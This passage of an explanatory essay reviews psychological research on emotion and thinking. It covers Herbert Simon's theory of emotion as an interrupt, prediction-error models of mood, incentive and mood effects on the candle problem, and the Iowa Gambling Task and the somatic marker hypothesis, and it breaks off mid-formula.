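By 1963, computer programs could prove theorems and play some chess, and some of their makers presented them as theories of human thought. The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected in *Science* that year that a person's thinking is part of a process of growth and development, that it begins in close association with emotions and never quite loses that association, and that almost everything people do serves several motives at once. He found none of this in existing programs or in any that people were planning. Chess programs were built only to win, but a father who plays chess with his daughter may also want to teach her an opening and keep her from giving up.

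Herbert Simon, who had helped to write several of these programs, accepted much of the criticism. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he conceded that emotion played almost no role in existing programs and that a single top-level goal seemed to drive most of them. He left growth and development to another paper and tried to show that a serial processor could have the other two characteristics. He was writing about human behaviour, but everything he proposed could also run on a computer.

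### Many motives in one processor

Simon assumed that the central nervous system is basically serial, meaning that what happens in it during a tenth of a second affects only about seven familiar items in memory. His main evidence was the narrow span of attention, and the two-task experiments have since provided better evidence. He also argued that parallel systems are hard to coordinate. If two parts work at the same time and use each other's results, each needs a way to track how recent those results are. Something must therefore keep the parts in step, and Simon thought it would have to be serial. This argument is weaker than it looked in 1967, because the units of a Hopfield network constantly use one another's results and settle on a stored pattern without anything coordinating their timing.

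In Simon's theory, goals form a hierarchy. To reach a certain street number, a person repeatedly walks a block and crosses the intersection until they arrive. Walking each block means alternating left and right steps until the block ends. Every step serves the goal at the top of the hierarchy, so such a system looks single-minded.

The simplest way to give it more goals is to queue them. This works only if each goal comes to an end, and Simon listed four ways it can. The person may achieve the goal, achieve it well enough, run out of time and take the best result so far, or give up after trying a certain set of methods. Simon called accepting a good-enough result "satisficing" and also proposed it as a more realistic standard of rationality than finding the best option. A chess player who satisfices might play the first move they find that wins at least a pawn.

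A queue also requires spare time. If a person's needs took 25 hours a day, some would never be met. Each need must also be signalled early enough to act on. Hunger, for example, must begin long before starvation, to leave time to find food.

Simon's other method was to put several requirements into one goal. A gentleman who wants dinner also wants it cooked, legally obtained and eaten with a knife and fork. Simon remarked that the man's goal could equally well be described as dining in his dinner jacket or as satisfying his hunger. Simon's chess programs already took account of the safety of the pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move. The father could likewise look for a move that is sound, instructive and not too crushing. A serial system can therefore serve several motives at once. Simon's reply to Neisser seems successful on this point, though he said little about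 what the father should do when no move meets all three requirements.

### Emotion as an interrupt

Some needs can't wait in a queue, so Simon added an interrupt system to his theory. The system must detect urgent events while other work goes on and be able to suspend that work. He identified it with much of what people call emotion.

Suppose a woman is solving a sudoku in her office. Her top goal is to finish the puzzle. Below it is the goal of filling the third row, and below that she is checking whether a 7 fits in the corner. She is getting hungry, so lunch is in the queue. Then the fire alarm sounds, and on Simon's account the following happens:

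1. A noticing process, which has been running alongside the puzzle, registers a loud and unexpected sound.
2. It stops the current program. "Leave the building" takes the place of "finish the puzzle", with "get to the stairs" and "stand up" below it.
3. Her autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and other organs, prepares her body for effort.
4. She feels these changes in her body as fear.
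5. Once she is safe, she goes back to the third row or abandons it.

Simon put the change of goals before bodily arousal because animals still behave emotionally after surgeons cut most of the connections between the central and autonomic nervous systems.

Computers have interrupts too. When someone presses a key, the processor saves the number in its program counter, loads the address of a short program that deals with the key, and then returns to the saved place. Simon allowed that the noticing might run in parallel with the main task, or that one serial processor might switch rapidly between the two. Either way, emotion in his sense doesn't set the brain apart from a von Neumann machine.

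It also does not make a person irrational. Simon thought that most emotional interruptions are adaptive, whether inherited or learned, as when trained soldiers take cover at the sound of approaching aircraft. They do harm when the stimulus is so intense and persistent that it keeps interrupting the person's response to it. For example, an alarm could be so loud that the woman cannot think about which staircase to use.

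The theory also explains why emotion tends to fade with practice. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off in alarm to look at the road. A skilled one has a single program for talking while keeping his balance, and it rarely needs interrupting. Simon also used interruption to explain why social life is emotional. Other people are the most active, unpredictable and important part of our surroundings, so they give us the most reasons to change course at short notice. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict them better.

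Simon knew that his theory left a good deal out. He said he would largely ignore bodily arousal and feeling, and he doubted that the theory covered the intense emotion people may have when listening to music, since nothing is being interrupted. Moods are an even larger gap. A person can be gloomy for a week without any event to trigger it and without dropping a task. A ringing telephone often interrupts people but usually leaves them calm, so interruption alone can't make a state emotional. The theory also has to explain how the noticing process detects what is urgent. For hunger and thirst, Simon proposed a drive that grows with the hours of deprivation until it crosses a threshold. That would hardly work for an insult, which is urgent only because of what it means to the person who hears it.

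### Emotion as a computation over value

Later theories start from this problem of what things are worth to a person. Inzlicht, Bartholow and Hirsh (2015), in *Emotional foundations of cognitive control*, define affect as any state that involves a judgement of "good-for-me" or "bad-for-me". That covers full emotions with an obvious cause and also moods without one. They argue that a conflict between goals produces a brief unpleasant reaction of its own, which draws attention to the conflict and supplies energy for resolving it. On this view people need some emotion to keep their thinking under control. (The neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic markers are another proposal about how the body signals value.)

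Many of these theories use a quantity called the prediction error, which is the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected:

δ = r − V

Here r is the reward and V the expectation. After each reward, the person moves the expectation part of the way towards what happened:

new V = V + αδ

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Someone who expects 4 points from a game and gets 10 has a prediction error of 6. If α is 0.5, they expect 7 next time, and another 10 points gives an error of only 3. In 2014, Robb Rutledge and colleagues tested whether such errors affect how people feel. They had 26 people choose between sure amounts and gambles, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were. Happiness depended less on how much people had won in total than on whether recent results had been better than expected. The same model worked for more than 18,000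 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

Eran Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues proposed in 2016 that mood reflects a running average of recent prediction errors. A simple version is

new mood = old mood + η(δ − old mood)

with η for how fast mood changes. If η is 0.2 and mood starts at 0, three surprises of +10 in a row raise it to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9. If everything then goes exactly as expected, it falls only gradually, to 3.9, 3.1 and 2.5. The person is still cheerful when the cause is well in the past.

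Such an average could be useful. If several fruit trees bear more than expected in spring, the other trees in the forest will probably do so too, and a good mood would raise an animal's expectations of all of them at once. This gives mood a function that Simon's interrupt lacks, because mood changes how a person approaches many tasks without stopping any of them. The average would also explain incidental emotion, since it doesn't record where the surprises came from. But fear and anger can both follow an unpleasant surprise and lead people to act very differently, so one number can't be the whole of emotion. The equations also don't explain why a prediction error should feel like anything.

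### The candle problem

Simon predicted that a stronger drive makes a person or animal less sensitive to everything outside the current goal. A very hungry rat running through a maze for food should learn less about the rest of the maze than a mildly hungry one. This narrowing should do no harm on a routine task, but it should be a handicap when the solution depends on something the person has dismissed as irrelevant.

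The German psychologist Karl Duncker designed a task of the latter kind, which appeared in English in 1945. The participant has to fix a candle to a wall so that it burns properly and doesn't drip on the table or floor. According to Behavioral Scientist's *How Incentives Hinder Innovation*, participants in one well-known version got a candle, a box, about fifty thumbtacks and a matchbox with about thirty-five matches. Tacking the candle to the wall makes the wax crumble, and the candle is too heavy to stick there with melted wax. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle on it.

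The problem is much harder when the tacks come in the box, because people then see the box as a container and don't think of using it as a shelf. Duncker called this difficulty in seeing a new use for a familiar object "functional fixedness". When Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with 57 students in 1952, 86 per cent of those given empty boxes solved the problem, compared with 41 per cent of those given full ones. Both groups had the same objects, so an experimenter can vary how much insight the task requires without changing anything else.

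### Prize money

Sam Glucksberg used both versions in 1962. He told some of the participants, all of them men, that the fastest quarter would get $5 each and the fastest of all $20, which was worth over $90 in 1997. The others worked without a prize. Everyone had 15 minutes. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, give the results:

| Version | Prize | People who solved it | Mean time (minutes) |
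|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (tacks outside the box) | No | 26 | 5.0 |
| Easy (tacks outside the box) | Yes | 30 | 3.7 |
| Hard (tacks in the box) | No | 22 | 7.4 |
| Hard (tacks in the box) | Yes | 16 | 11.1 |

The prize made people faster when the solution was fairly obvious and slower when it required them to see the box differently. Glucksberg found the same pattern in a test of word recognition. With a prize at stake, people took 34 seconds instead of 47 to recognise familiar words such as "church", but 200 instead of 152 for unfamiliar ones such as "vignette". He had expected this, reasoning that if a strong drive strengthens whatever response comes most easily, it should help when that response is right and hurt when it is wrong.

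Kenneth McGraw and John McCullers reported a similar effect in 1979, using puzzles in which people measure out a set amount of water with jugs of fixed sizes. Nine puzzles in a row had the same kind of solution, and the tenth needed a different one. People who could earn money took 289 seconds on the tenth, compared with 181 for unpaid people. The delay came before those who could earn money found the new method, so they were not just checking their answers more carefully.

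An older experiment by Harry Bahrick fits Simon's prediction more directly. He paid one group, but not another, to learn the names of geometric shapes, and later tested what both groups remembered of the colours, for which neither was paid. The paid group learned the names in fewer trials (16.9 against 19.6) but did worse on the colours (6.1 against 7.6). However, Bahrick had also told the unpaid group not to try hard, so money was not the only difference between the groups.

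Glucksberg's result has become famous in books on management, but a later experiment did not clearly reproduce it. Ramm, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2014), in *Incentives and creativity in groups*, gave the hard version to 79 students in Bergen and offered some of them a chance to win 1,000 kroner (about $165) for being the fastest. Of those with a chance of a prize, 72 per cent solved the problem, compared with 77 per cent of the others. Those who succeeded took 6.5 minutes on average with a prize and 5.4 without. Both differences are in the same direction as Glucksberg's, but small enough to be due to chance. Limiting the comparison to men, as Glucksberg had done, made no difference. The researchers also gave the problem to 25 pairs of students, and every pair solved it, with or without a prize.

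This is still not strong evidence that Glucksberg was wrong. With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points either way. In Glucksberg's experiment, the number of solvers fell from 22 to 16. A proportional fall in Bergen would have taken the success rate from 77 per cent to 56, and a fall of 21 points is just inside that margin. The Bergen students also got a box of matches instead of a matchbook, which gave them an extra solution because a matchbox can hold up a candle too.

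Other studies suggest that any harm from prizes is neither large nor general. In the master's thesis *The Interactions of Reward Contingencies, Achievement Goals, and Emotions on Insight Problem*, Wu (2014) compared different types of reward among 154 students in Taipei and found no difference in how well they solved insight problems. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments on many kinds of tasks, and the most common result was that money did not change average performance. It helped most where more effort directly improves performance, as in clerical work or recalling a list. For problem solving, they counted two results in which incentives helped and two in which they hurt, and one of each came from Glucksberg's experiment. They expected the harmful effects to be controversial and urged other researchers to try to replicate them.

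The effect of a reward also seems to depend on what it is for, which in Glucksberg's experiment was speed. In 2012, Kris Byron and Shalini Khazanchi combined the results of 60 studies of reward and creativity. Rewards tended to improve creative work when people knew they would get them for being creative, and to harm it slightly when people got them just for finishing or for general performance.

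### Very large stakes

Most experimenters can't afford to offer prizes worth a month of a participant's spending. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2005; final version 2009) got around this by working in a rural town in India. They randomly assigned 87 residents to a maximum reward of 4, 40 or 400 rupees for each of six games. An average person in rural India spent close to 400 rupees in a month.

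In one of the games, players had to fit nine metal quarter circles into a wooden frame. Eight go in easily, but the ninth fits only if the player arranges all of them in a particular way. Within four minutes, 8 of the 28 players offered small rewards had fitted all nine, as had 13 of the 30 offered medium rewards, but only 3 of the 29 offered large ones. Across all six games, players reached the top level of performance 26 per cent of the time with small rewards, 22 per cent with medium ones and 6 per cent with large ones.

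Functional fixedness can't explain all of this. Performance also fell in a game that involved repeating a sequence of coloured lights, where the player has no wrong idea to overcome. Ariely and colleagues had expected large rewards to help with games of concentration, but the rewards didn't help. A more general explanation is that very high stakes make people too tense or distract them with thoughts of the money. But the effect was clear in only three of the six games, and with about thirty people in each group, the exact percentages are not very reliable.

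In another experiment, the same researchers had 24 students at MIT do two tasks, once for up to $30 each and once for up to $300 each. The students had to press two keys in turn as often as possible, and to find pairs of numbers that add up to 10. With the larger reward, they pressed the keys more often but solved fewer sums. The researchers also found that 39 people in Chicago solved, on average, 1.16 out of three anagrams in private but 0.67 in front of an audience, for the same pay. So a strong motive can interfere with thinking even without extra money.

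A much larger study since then found no such decline. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that often lead people into known errors of judgement, some of them for stakes of more than a month's income. The students with high stakes spent about 40 per cent longer on their answers, but their answers were only slightly better or no better. The studies in India and Nairobi used different tasks, and nobody in Nairobi had to solve a fiddly puzzle against the clock, so both results could be right. But the larger study makes it hard to maintain that high stakes generally make people think worse, or that people reason badly in experiments only because they have no reason to try.

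### Mood

Winning a prize and watching a comedy may both put a person in a good mood, but only the prize depends on how well they do the task. *Positive affect versus reward* (Chiew and Braver, 2011) therefore treats pleasant feeling and reward as separate influences on the control of thought. To test the effect of mood, an experimenter must produce a feeling unrelated to the problem.

Alice Isen, Kimberly Daubman and Gary Nowicki did this with the hard version of the candle problem in 1987. In the first experiment, 75 per cent of students who first watched a few minutes of comedy solved the problem, compared with 20 per cent of those who watched a film about mathematics. To test whether any kind of arousal would have this effect, the researchers also tried a distressing film and brief exercise in later experiments. Neither helped as the comedy did. In the same series, a small bag of sweets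 improved people's performance on a word puzzle.

Isen suggested this happened because good moods bring a wider range of ideas to mind, which makes unusual connections easier. That would be nearly the opposite of what Glucksberg thought a prize does. But each group had fewer than 20 people. In a group of 15, one person changes the result by almost 7 percentage points, and a difference of 55 points is suspiciously large to come from watching a few minutes of film.

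*A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) combined 102 results from many kinds of creative task. It expressed each effect as a correlation r, which is 0 if mood makes no difference and 1 if mood determines the result. People in good moods did better than people in neutral ones, but only by r = 0.15. Bad moods did not differ reliably from neutral ones (−0.03) or from good ones (0.04). If half of all people solve a problem, r = 0.15 corresponds to success rates of about 57 per cent in a good mood and 43 per cent in a neutral one. Isen's 75 and 20 per cent in the candle experiment correspond to an r of about 0.55, roughly four times the average effect.

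Moods differ in more than how pleasant they are. In the meta-analysis, happiness helped more than relaxation, although both are pleasant. Sadness had little effect, and fear was associated with less creative work. De Dreu, Baas and Nijstad (2008), in *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood creativity link*, proposed that a mood's effect on creativity depends first on how much it energises a person. Happy people in their experiments produced original ideas by moving flexibly between topics, while angry or fearful people did so by persisting with the same topic. This is hard to reconcile with the finding on fear, unless persistence makes up for lost flexibility only in some tasks. In brainstorming, listing more ideas of one kind may eventually produce an original one, but repeatedly trying to melt the candle to the wall won't solve the candle problem.

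Davis (2009), in *Understanding the relationship between mood and creativity*, reached similar conclusions from 62 experiments and 10 other studies. The benefit of a good mood depended on the type of task and on whether the comparison group was in a neutral or a bad mood. The results also suggested that creative performance does not keep rising as feelings become more intense. This somewhat resembles what Ariely and colleagues found with money.

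An average across brainstorming, word puzzles and the candle problem can't show whether Isen and her colleagues got their result by chance or whether the candle problem is unusually sensitive to mood. Repeating their experiment would help, but it would need far more people than the original, about 170 in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.15.

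## Emotion in decisions under uncertainty: the Iowa Gambling Task

The comedy film was unrelated to the candle task, and mood experiments like this can't show what happens when the decision itself frightens or tempts the person making it. Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa studied that kind of emotion in patients who had lost part of it after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the front of the brain.

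### Patients who reasoned well and decided badly

One of these patients, E.V.R., was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that his intellect was still intact afterwards. He got a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires working out a sorting rule from feedback and noticing when it changes. He also solved social and ethical problems about as well as healthy people when they were described to him in words. But in his own life he kept deciding against his interests and didn't learn from the results. He lost his job, his savings and two marriages, and could spend hours choosing a restaurant.

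Patients like E.V.R. also showed little emotion where most people would show a lot. Damasio's group measured this by skin conductance, which rises when excitement or alarm makes a person sweat slightly. Pictures of mutilated bodies and social catastrophes raised it in healthy people but not in these patients, although their response to a loud noise was normal. Damasio concluded that the loss of emotion was causing the bad decisions, but these observations don't rule out the possibility that the injury damaged emotion and decision-making separately.

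### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, set out how emotion might normally help. Suppose a friend asks a woman to lend him money for a new restaurant. On Damasio's account, the following happens:

1. She has had a similar experience. She once lent money to a cousin's business, lost it, and felt sick about it.
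2. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex has kept a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. Other areas keep the facts.
3. When the friend asks, she recalls the facts of the earlier loan, and the link sets off the old emotion at nearly the same time.
4. Her body changes and her brain senses the change, which Damasio calls the "body loop". Alternatively, the areas that sense the body take on the same pattern directly, without any change in the body. This is the "as if" loop.
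5. The resulting pattern marks the option of lending as bad. She may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may influence her without her noticing.
6. She drops the option or looks at it more critically, and reasons about what is left.

A somatic marker therefore reduces the amount of reasoning a decision requires. Ten options with ten possible outcomes each make a hundred pairs to consider one at a time, and immediately rejecting eight options leaves only twenty. A marker narrows the choices within a task, whereas Simon's interrupt makes a person switch to another task. Damasio argued that without markers, all the options look about equally good, and the person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and error-prone. His patients could still recall the facts of a situation, but the facts no longer brought back the feeling.

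### Four decks of cards

E.V.R. did well on every existing laboratory test, so the Iowa group designed one that he might fail. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and takes cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the payoffs or that the game ends after 100 cards. The first ten cards of each deck work out as follows:

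| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Result of ten cards | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | 1,000 − 1,250 = −$250 | −$25 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | 1,000 − 1,250 = −$250 | −$25 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | 500 − 250 = +$250 | +$25 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | 500 − 250 = +$250 | +$25 |

Decks A and B look better at first. Deck B's penalty comes on the ninth card, after the player has won $800 from that deck without a loss. After four cards from each, the player is up $250 on deck A and $150 on deck C, but deck A falls behind on the fifth card.

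In 1994 Bechara and colleagues gave the task to 44 healthy people, six patients with ventromedial damage and nine with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy people and the patients with damage elsewhere favoured decks A and B at first and gradually moved to C and D. Those with ventromedial damage avoided a deck after a heavy loss but soon went back to it. They lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. E.V.R. did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later.

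The researchers then recorded skin conductance during the game. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people. The healthy players began to sweat in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and this response grew as the game went on. The patients sweated after they lost money but never beforehand.

In the best-known version of the experiment, reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they thought was going on. According to The Seattle Times' *Study* (1997), all ten healthy players had a hunch by about card 50 that A and B were riskier, and by card 80 seven of them could explain how to win. They had already begun to sweat before risky cards and to avoid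 the bad decks. The three who never worked out the strategy still chose well. Several patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The researchers concluded that unconscious emotional signals guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without such signals may not be enough.

### What the players knew

"Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" is an easy question to answer badly. A player may have a suspicion and not think it worth mentioning. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, had 20 students play with the original questions and another 20 with much more detailed ones. The second group rated each deck, named the one they would keep if they could have only one, and estimated its wins, its losses and how often the losses came. From these estimates the researchers calculated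 what each player should expect a deck to pay:

expected result = win per card − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who thinks deck B pays $100 a card and costs $1,250 once in ten cards should expect to lose an average of $25 a card, because $100 − (1 ÷ 10) × $1,250 = −$25.

Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far, because players can judge only by the cards they have seen. From the first round of questions onwards, most players could identify one of these decks, and they did so more reliably than they chose one. Nearly everyone who chose well also gave estimates that justified the choice. Only two players ever chose well and named a good deck without giving such estimates. One was playing more or less at random, and the other had explained her preference in words.

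This removes most of the evidence that people make good choices before they know why. The original evidence was also weaker than its fame suggests, because players' early preference for the good decks, before they reported any hunch, was not statistically significant. But Maia and McClelland acknowledged that players who can report knowledge when asked may not have used it when choosing just before, and they did not measure skin conductance.

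Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the hypothesis was never mainly about unconscious knowledge. It holds that an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps turn knowledge into action. They thought the new results even supported this, since players who knew the better deck often took a card from another. They also asked why patients who knew which decks were bad didn't sweat, if sweating simply reflects what a player knows.

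Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that a player who is still unsure about the decks has good reason to try several of them. They also calculated that by card 50, at least 80 per cent of their players knew, on every measure, that C and D were the good decks in the long run. In the 1997 experiment, there was no significant difference in sweating before about that point, so conscious knowledge could have caused the sweating. In the patients, an injury might cut the path from knowledge to both sweating and choice. Their reply seems adequate on the timing, but on the patients it offers another possible explanation without showing that it is correct.

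Maia and McClelland had suggested a further test in which players also do a second task that occupies their working memory. If unconscious signals are enough to guide choices, this load should do little harm. Singh (2024), in *Bittersweet memories and somatic marker hypothesis*, cites work by Hinson and colleagues in which such a load interfered with the bodily signals and made people choose worse. Playing the game well therefore appears to require the same limited capacity that people use for deliberate thought.

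### What the sweating measures

Skin conductance rises with excitement as well as fear, so it can't show whether a player expects something good or bad. In the original game, the bad decks also have more variable payoffs. The standard deviation (how far results typically lie from their average) is about $135 for the first ten cards of deck A and $375 for deck B, but only $25 for C and $75 for D. Players might sweat because a lot of money is at stake on the next card, whether or not the deck is bad.

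In 2002 Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks, rather than the bad ones, were more variable. Players now sweated more before taking cards from the good decks, but still chose them more often. Damasio's group replied that the sweating might have reflected a negative marker in the original game and a positive one in the modified game. This is possible, but then a player couldn't tell from sweating alone whether to take a card or avoid it, and the group had not identified another bodily signal that would indicate which to do.

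Later studies have had mixed results. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, players could name one of the best decks when first asked, but had trouble keeping up as losses turned A and B from the best decks into the worst. Their choices improved once they had the relevant knowledge, whether or not their bodily responses differed between decks. Merchán-Clavellino, Salguero-Alcañiz and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders*, did find a connection between bodily responses and choices. Among 29 students, the 15 who sweated more before bad decks than before good ones took 56 of their 100 cards from the good decks, and the other 14 took 49. The difference is small, and because the researchers formed the groups from sweating recorded during the game, students who understood the decks better might have both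 sweated more before the bad ones and chosen them less.

### The popularity of deck B

The hypothesis predicts that healthy players will learn to avoid both bad decks, and deck B most of all if the strength of a marker depends on the size of the loss. Many healthy players like deck B. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, counted how many of the 100 cards Maia and McClelland's students took from each deck on average:

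| Deck | Average result per card | Cards taken, original questions | Cards taken, detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$25 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| B | −$25 | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| C | +$25 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| D | +$25 | 28.0 | 32.6 |

Researchers usually score the task by subtracting the number of cards taken from decks A and B from the number taken from C and D. With the original questions the score is about 17. This apparent moderate success comes almost entirely from players taking more cards from C than from A. They took practically as many cards from B as from D, although someone who takes 27 cards from B meets the $1,250 penalty three times and loses $1,050 overall. At $25 a card, a score of 17 is worth about $430, while a player who took only good cards could expect $2,500.

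Chiu and colleagues think that players choose decks by how often they win, not by how much they win in the long run. Decks B and D both win on nine cards in ten. Deck C has five penalties in its first ten cards, but each only cancels the $50 win, so the player breaks even. Only deck A produces frequent net losses. Chiu and Lin (2007) had already tested this explanation in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* They changed the amounts so that deck C lost $50 on five cards in ten and won $100 on the others. It still gained $250 over ten cards. Forty-eight students played this version twice. Both times, they preferred B and D to A and C, and took about as many cards from C as from A.

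This is awkward for both sides of the earlier dispute, because neither somatic markers nor conscious knowledge did much to keep these players away from a deck that was costing them money. Healthy people may still have some foresight, since those asked the detailed questions took about ten more cards from deck D than from deck B. Chiu and colleagues suspect that the questions drew attention to deck B's faults. However, the difference in total performance between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

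The result also matters to clinicians, who have used the task since 2007 to assess decision-making in a range of neurological and psychiatric conditions. If healthy people often choose deck B, a patient's preference for it is poor evidence of brain damage. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Twenty Years After the Iowa Gambling Task*, found more than 800 papers related to the task by 2017, but still listed as an open question whether players choose by long-run value or by how often they win. Lin, Huang and Chiu (2022), in *Iowa Gambling Task, Somatic Marker Hypothesis, and Neuroeconomics*, favour the frequency explanation and think the somatic marker hypothesis needs reformulating.

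### Reversing a learned preference

In 1994 the Iowa group described their patients as short-sighted, drawn to the immediate $100 and insensitive to later losses. Maia and McClelland pointed out that each penalty arrives on the same card as a win, so the game has no later losses. A player who cared only about the next card would still do best with decks C and D.

They suggested that the patients can't easily give up a learned preference. Decks A and B are better at first, so a good player has to learn to prefer them and then switch to the other decks. In 1994 Edmund Rolls and colleagues had tested patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes on a much simpler task, in which touching one pattern won a point and touching another lost one. When the experimenters swapped the patterns, the patients could say that the rule had changed but kept touching the pattern that used to win.

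Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then tested the idea on the gambling task itself. They rearranged the cards so that A and B no longer looked better at the start, without changing anything else. Patients with ventromedial damage played this version about as well as healthy people. If a lack of markers had kept them from telling good decks from bad, they should have failed this version too. Patients with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, an area that matters for working memory, had trouble in both versions.

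Damasio's group replied that stopping a habit requires a stop signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They also noted that many of their patients do well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes. Neither argument is very strong. If any signal that stops a habit counts as a somatic marker, the hypothesis only renames the patients' difficulty. The signal also needn't involve the body at all, because the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions. As for the card test, switching from sorting by colour to sorting by shape seems to depend on a different part of the frontal lobes from learning that a rewarded choice has become a bad one.

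### Players with little bodily feedback

If markers travel through the body, people whose brains receive little information from it should do badly on the gambling task. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate, so patients no longer have the normal racing heart or sweaty palms. Heims and colleagues found in 2004 that these patients could still do the task. In 2001, North and O'Carroll had found no impairment in people with spinal cord injuries, which block much of the sensation from the body.

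Damasio can explain both results with the "as if" loop. The patients had decades of normal experience before they fell ill or were injured, and their brains might still reproduce the pattern of a bodily state without the state itself. Some signals from the body also reach the brain through other nerves and the blood. These points are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. Good decisions can't count against it if they are taken as evidence for the body loop when there is a bodily response and for the "as if" loop when there isn't.

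*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* is more critical and describes the hypothesis as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory that emotional feelings are perceptions of changes in the body. Damasio once illustrated his idea with a squirrel that sees a cat, gets a jolt from its body and runs. The brain must already have recognised the cat to produce the jolt, so sending the information through the body and back seems slow and likely to add noise.

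Some evidence points the other way. In 2004, Martin, Bechara and colleagues gave the task to a few epilepsy patients with implants that stimulate the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the internal organs to the brain. The patients chose better when the researchers secretly switched on weak stimulation. This is the right kind of experiment because it changes the signal without changing the cards. But the group was very small, and vagus stimulation also affects alertness.

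### A gamble in which emotion got in the way

In the card game, people without normal emotional reactions lost money. Baba Shiv, George Loewenstein, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a game in which such people might win more than others, and published the results in 2005. Each player got $20 and made 20 decisions. In each round, they could keep a dollar or bet it on the toss of a coin. If they lost, the dollar was gone; if they won, they got $2.50. The average return on a bet is therefore

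0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25

for a dollar. Someone who always bets can expect to finish with $25, and has only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than the original $20.

The players were 19 healthy people, 7 patients with damage to brain areas unrelated to emotion, and 15 patients with damage to areas important for emotion. The areas important for emotion included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, regions that sense the state of the body, and the amygdala, which responds to threats.

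| Group | Rounds in which they bet | Bets after losing the previous one | Average final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion-related areas | 84% | 85% | $25.70 |
| Healthy people | 58% | 41% | $22.80 |
| Damage to other areas | 61% | 37% | $20.07 |

The betting rates are better evidence than the final amounts, which depend partly on luck. Someone who bets in 84 per cent of rounds can expect about $24.20, so the first group won more tosses than average and the third group won fewer. A cautious person might reasonably refuse all the bets, but the tosses are independent, so losing one is no reason to refuse the next. Healthy people became much more reluctant to bet after a loss, while the patients with damage to emotion-related areas bet as readily as before.

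The groups were small and mixed several kinds of injury, so the experiment can't show which area matters. Its results are consistent with a later study, from 2010, in which Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs tested two patients with amygdala damage. The patients accepted gambles with equal chances of winning and losing similar amounts, which most people refuse because they mind losing more than they enjoy winning.

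The results of the two games are consistent if the patients react too little, or too briefly, to losses. A $1,250 loss in the card game shows that deck B contains such cards, whereas losing a coin toss reveals nothing about the next one. A strong reaction to losses therefore helps in the card game but costs money in the coin-toss game. In their 2005 reply to Maia and McClelland, Bechara and colleagues accepted that emotions can lead to bad decisions as well as good ones, and listed the question of which circumstances lead to each as one for future research.

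Singh's experiments are a recent attempt to answer that question. In one, 137 students wrote about a happy and an unhappy memory before playing the card game. Those who recalled the unhappy memory first took more cards from the good decks than those who recalled it last. Singh attributes this to the effort of controlling the first emotion. But the students who recalled the unhappy memory first had just written about a happy one when they started to play, so their mood may explain the result instead.

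### Emotion or learned value

The coin-toss game is a counterexample to the claim that good decisions always need emotion. A narrower claim is that people need emotion when they have to learn from experience what their options are worth. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as emotion. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (Verweij, Senior and colleagues, 2015) adopts the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's definition of emotion as "the process by which the brain determines or computes the value of a ...". On that definition, every player who learns to prefer one deck uses emotion, whether or not they sweat or feel anything.

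A simple learning model shows how far value alone can go. Merchán-Clavellino and colleagues used one in which the player has an expectation, E, for each deck. For each card the player takes from another deck, the expectation fades:

new E = A × old E

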